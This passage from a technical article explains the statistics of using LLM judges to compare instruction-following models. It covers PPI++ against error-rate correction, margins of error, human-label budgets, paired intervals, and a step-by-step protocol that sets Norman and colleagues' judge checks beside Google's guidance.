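For a judge that guesses, J is zero, so λ is too, and the estimate is simply the human rate. PPI++ therefore avoids the huge errors that the correction formula produces with weak judges. The difference is large even in the example of models A and B. These are the 95% margins, in points either way, with 200 randomly chosen human labels per model and as many judge labels as needed:

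| Method | Model A | Model B | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Correction with own error rates | 4.9 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| PPI++ | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

For model B, the correction formula gives a worse estimate than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can do better. Even when both are 90%, it does so only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the correction to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

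None of the three methods can establish the true four-point gap with 200 labels per model. Reducing the margin of error to four points would take about 490 labels per model with PPI++, 820 with human labels alone, and 1,440 with the correction formula. If each label takes five minutes, labeling for both models would take about 80 hours with PPI++ and 137 with human labels alone. Even then, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time, and raising that to 80% would take twice as many labels.

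Lee and colleagues give an example that needs only about 200 labels for an interval less than ten points wide, but it is unusually favourable. The judge accepts 30% of all answers and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected rate is zero, and the interval is narrower because the part below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted 70% of all answers, the formula would require about 540 labels.

On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ was the only method to put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead, at 14.9 points with Mistral Large and 13.7 with the Gemma judge. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky sample may partly explain this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also favours PPI++ over the correction formula, and by Fiedler's account, the advantage of PPI++ in simulations was greatest when the judge was weak.

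### Which answers people should label

Prediction-powered inference needs a human-labeled sample that resembles the full test. Suppose people label only hard prompts, on which model A complies half the time. With the error rates above, the judge would accept 57.5% of those answers. The original method would then estimate 50 + (80 − 57.5), or 72.5%, although the true rate on the full test is 80%.

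The correction formula still gives 80%, because it uses only the error rates. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it requires the judge to make errors at the same rate on hard and easy prompts, which is doubtful if violations on hard prompts are subtler. Drawing the sample at random from the test avoids the problem for both methods.

A random sample may contain few violations, which makes specificity hard to measure. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a Chrome for Developers guide, includes an example set with 10 cases that should pass and 20 that should fail, some of them subtly. That is enough to expose a very lenient judge but not to correct its scores, because with 20 failures a measured specificity of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points.

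Another way to get more violations is to create them. Dev and colleagues built software that edits good answers so that they break a requirement. The software added violations to 16 records of agents' work. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 11 of them, and three other judges each detected 14. People had to amend 14 of the 16 edited records, so the method still needs human work. The added violations may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so they can't replace labels on the real answers.

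### How many labels a judge can save

With enough judge labels, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The reduction is 56% for model A and 28% for model B.

The saving is limited when the judge is no better than the model it scores. On a task with a right answer, a judge that marks by solving the task itself is right about as often as it can solve the task. If the model is right with probability θ and the judge is no better, the judge's verdicts are right with probability at most θ.

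The most useful judge within that limit never accepts a wrong answer and makes all its mistakes by rejecting right ones. Its correlation with the true labels satisfies

ρ² = 1 − 1 / (2θ)

This is always below one half, since θ can't exceed 1. The judge saves at most 37.5% of the human labels when the model is right 80% of the time, and 47% when it is right 95% of the time. A better formula probably can't raise this limit. The main estimator in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* is designed to get the most out of the labels, and it is equivalent to PPI++ when verdicts are yes-or-no and samples are large.

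The limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better model is available to judge them. It doesn't apply where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a judge may reliably notice that a poem contains the letter "e" without being able to write a good poem that avoids it. Even a judge that is better than the model may not save many labels. The judge in the example assesses 84% of model B's answers correctly, while B complies 76% of the time, but using the judge saves only 28% of the labels.

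### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Even a perfect judge leaves sampling error, because another set of prompts would have given a somewhat different score. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on IFBench's 300 prompts has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points. For a score of 97% on IFEval's 541 prompts, the margin is plus or minus 1.4 points, far more than the gap between the two highest published scores.

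The n here should count prompts rather than constraints. A model that misreads a prompt may break several of its constraints at once, so treating them as independent makes the margin too small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* addresses the same problem for pairs of comments on the same paper. It recalculates its result 10,000 times, each time redrawing whole papers at random and varying the judge's error rates within their uncertainty, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

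Comparing two models on the same prompts usually reduces the margin, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. Only the prompts on which the models differ affect the gap. If A alone passes b prompts and B alone passes c, the gap is (b − c) / n and its margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose model A passes 165 of 300 prompts and model B passes 150, a gap of 5 points. If the models answered different sets of 300 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the gap is 8.0 points. If they answered the same prompts, and A alone passed 30 and B alone passed 15, the margin is 4.3 points, so the interval excludes zero. If A alone passed 60 and B alone passed 45, the gap is still 5 points but the margin is 6.7. Readers can't distinguish these cases if the evaluator publishes only the two scores.

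More prompts reduce sampling error but not the judge's bias. In the first example, the judge's scores give B a false lead of 4.2 points. Without pairing, the margin of error is 6.1 points with 300 prompts, so a careful evaluator would hesitate to name a winner. With 30,000 prompts, it falls to 0.6 points, and the evaluator would confidently name the wrong winner. Money for a larger test may therefore be better spent on human labels.

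### A protocol for comparing two models

These steps assume that someone wants to know which of two models follows instructions better and plans to use model judges.

1. Before collecting any answers, choose the metric, the rule for averaging, the treatment of ties, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Give both models the same prompts and store every answer, so that another judge can score them later.
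3. Use at least two judges from families unrelated to either model, to limit own-family preference.
4. If the judges compare answers in pairs, show each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties.
5. Draw a random sample of prompts and have people label both models' answers to them, without seeing the models' names or the judges' verdicts. Calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.
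6. Calculate the gap from the raw scores, from the human labels alone, and from PPI++ with each model's own labels. Give each a paired interval, and state whether it covers the choice of prompts, the human sample, repeated runs of the judge, or all three.
7. Publish the exact version of each judge, its full prompt and settings, its error rates for each model, and the number of model versions tested, including any left out.
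8. Report whether the order holds for each judge, each method of calculation and any other metric that would have been reasonable.

The human labels in the fifth step are the most expensive part, and many evaluators will want to skip them. Skipping them is probably reasonable if both judges put the same model ahead by 20 points, since only very large differences in the judges' errors could reverse the order. For a gap of three or four points, the labels are essential, and a few hundred may still leave the result undecided. In that case, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable estimate.

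### Norman and colleagues' protocol and Google's guidance

Norman and colleagues propose a shorter list of checks to run on a judge before using it. They recommend that evaluators report kappa as the main measure of agreement, swap the order of answers, repeat the judgments at least three times, and test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one labelled for preference and one for correctness. If the judge's repeatability is above 0.95, its preference for one position must be below 0.10. The 0.10 threshold is lenient, because it allows a judge to pick the first answer almost 60% of the time.

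These checks concern the judge in general rather than the two models being compared, so the judge that put model B ahead of model A could pass them all. Its kappa with the human labels would be 0.75 on A's answers and 0.51 on B's. The lower figure is about equal to the best result among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on MT-Bench, though the tasks differ and the figures aren't strictly comparable. A respectable kappa evidently doesn't rule out a reversed ranking, and only separate error rates for each model would reveal the problem.

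According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google's October 2026 guidance recommends scoring the same output several times and suspecting an ambiguous rubric if the scores vary widely. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, having separate evaluators score separate criteria, and running at least two different models on the same output.

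Both sets of advice include repeated runs and chance-corrected agreement. Norman and colleagues add the swapped order and the second benchmark, while Google adds the separate criteria and the second judge. According to Lagonsin, Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice, without immediate human review, when evaluation quality deteriorates. This works if only one judge changes but fails if both overlook the same violations, which is fairly likely given how strongly judges' errors are correlated.
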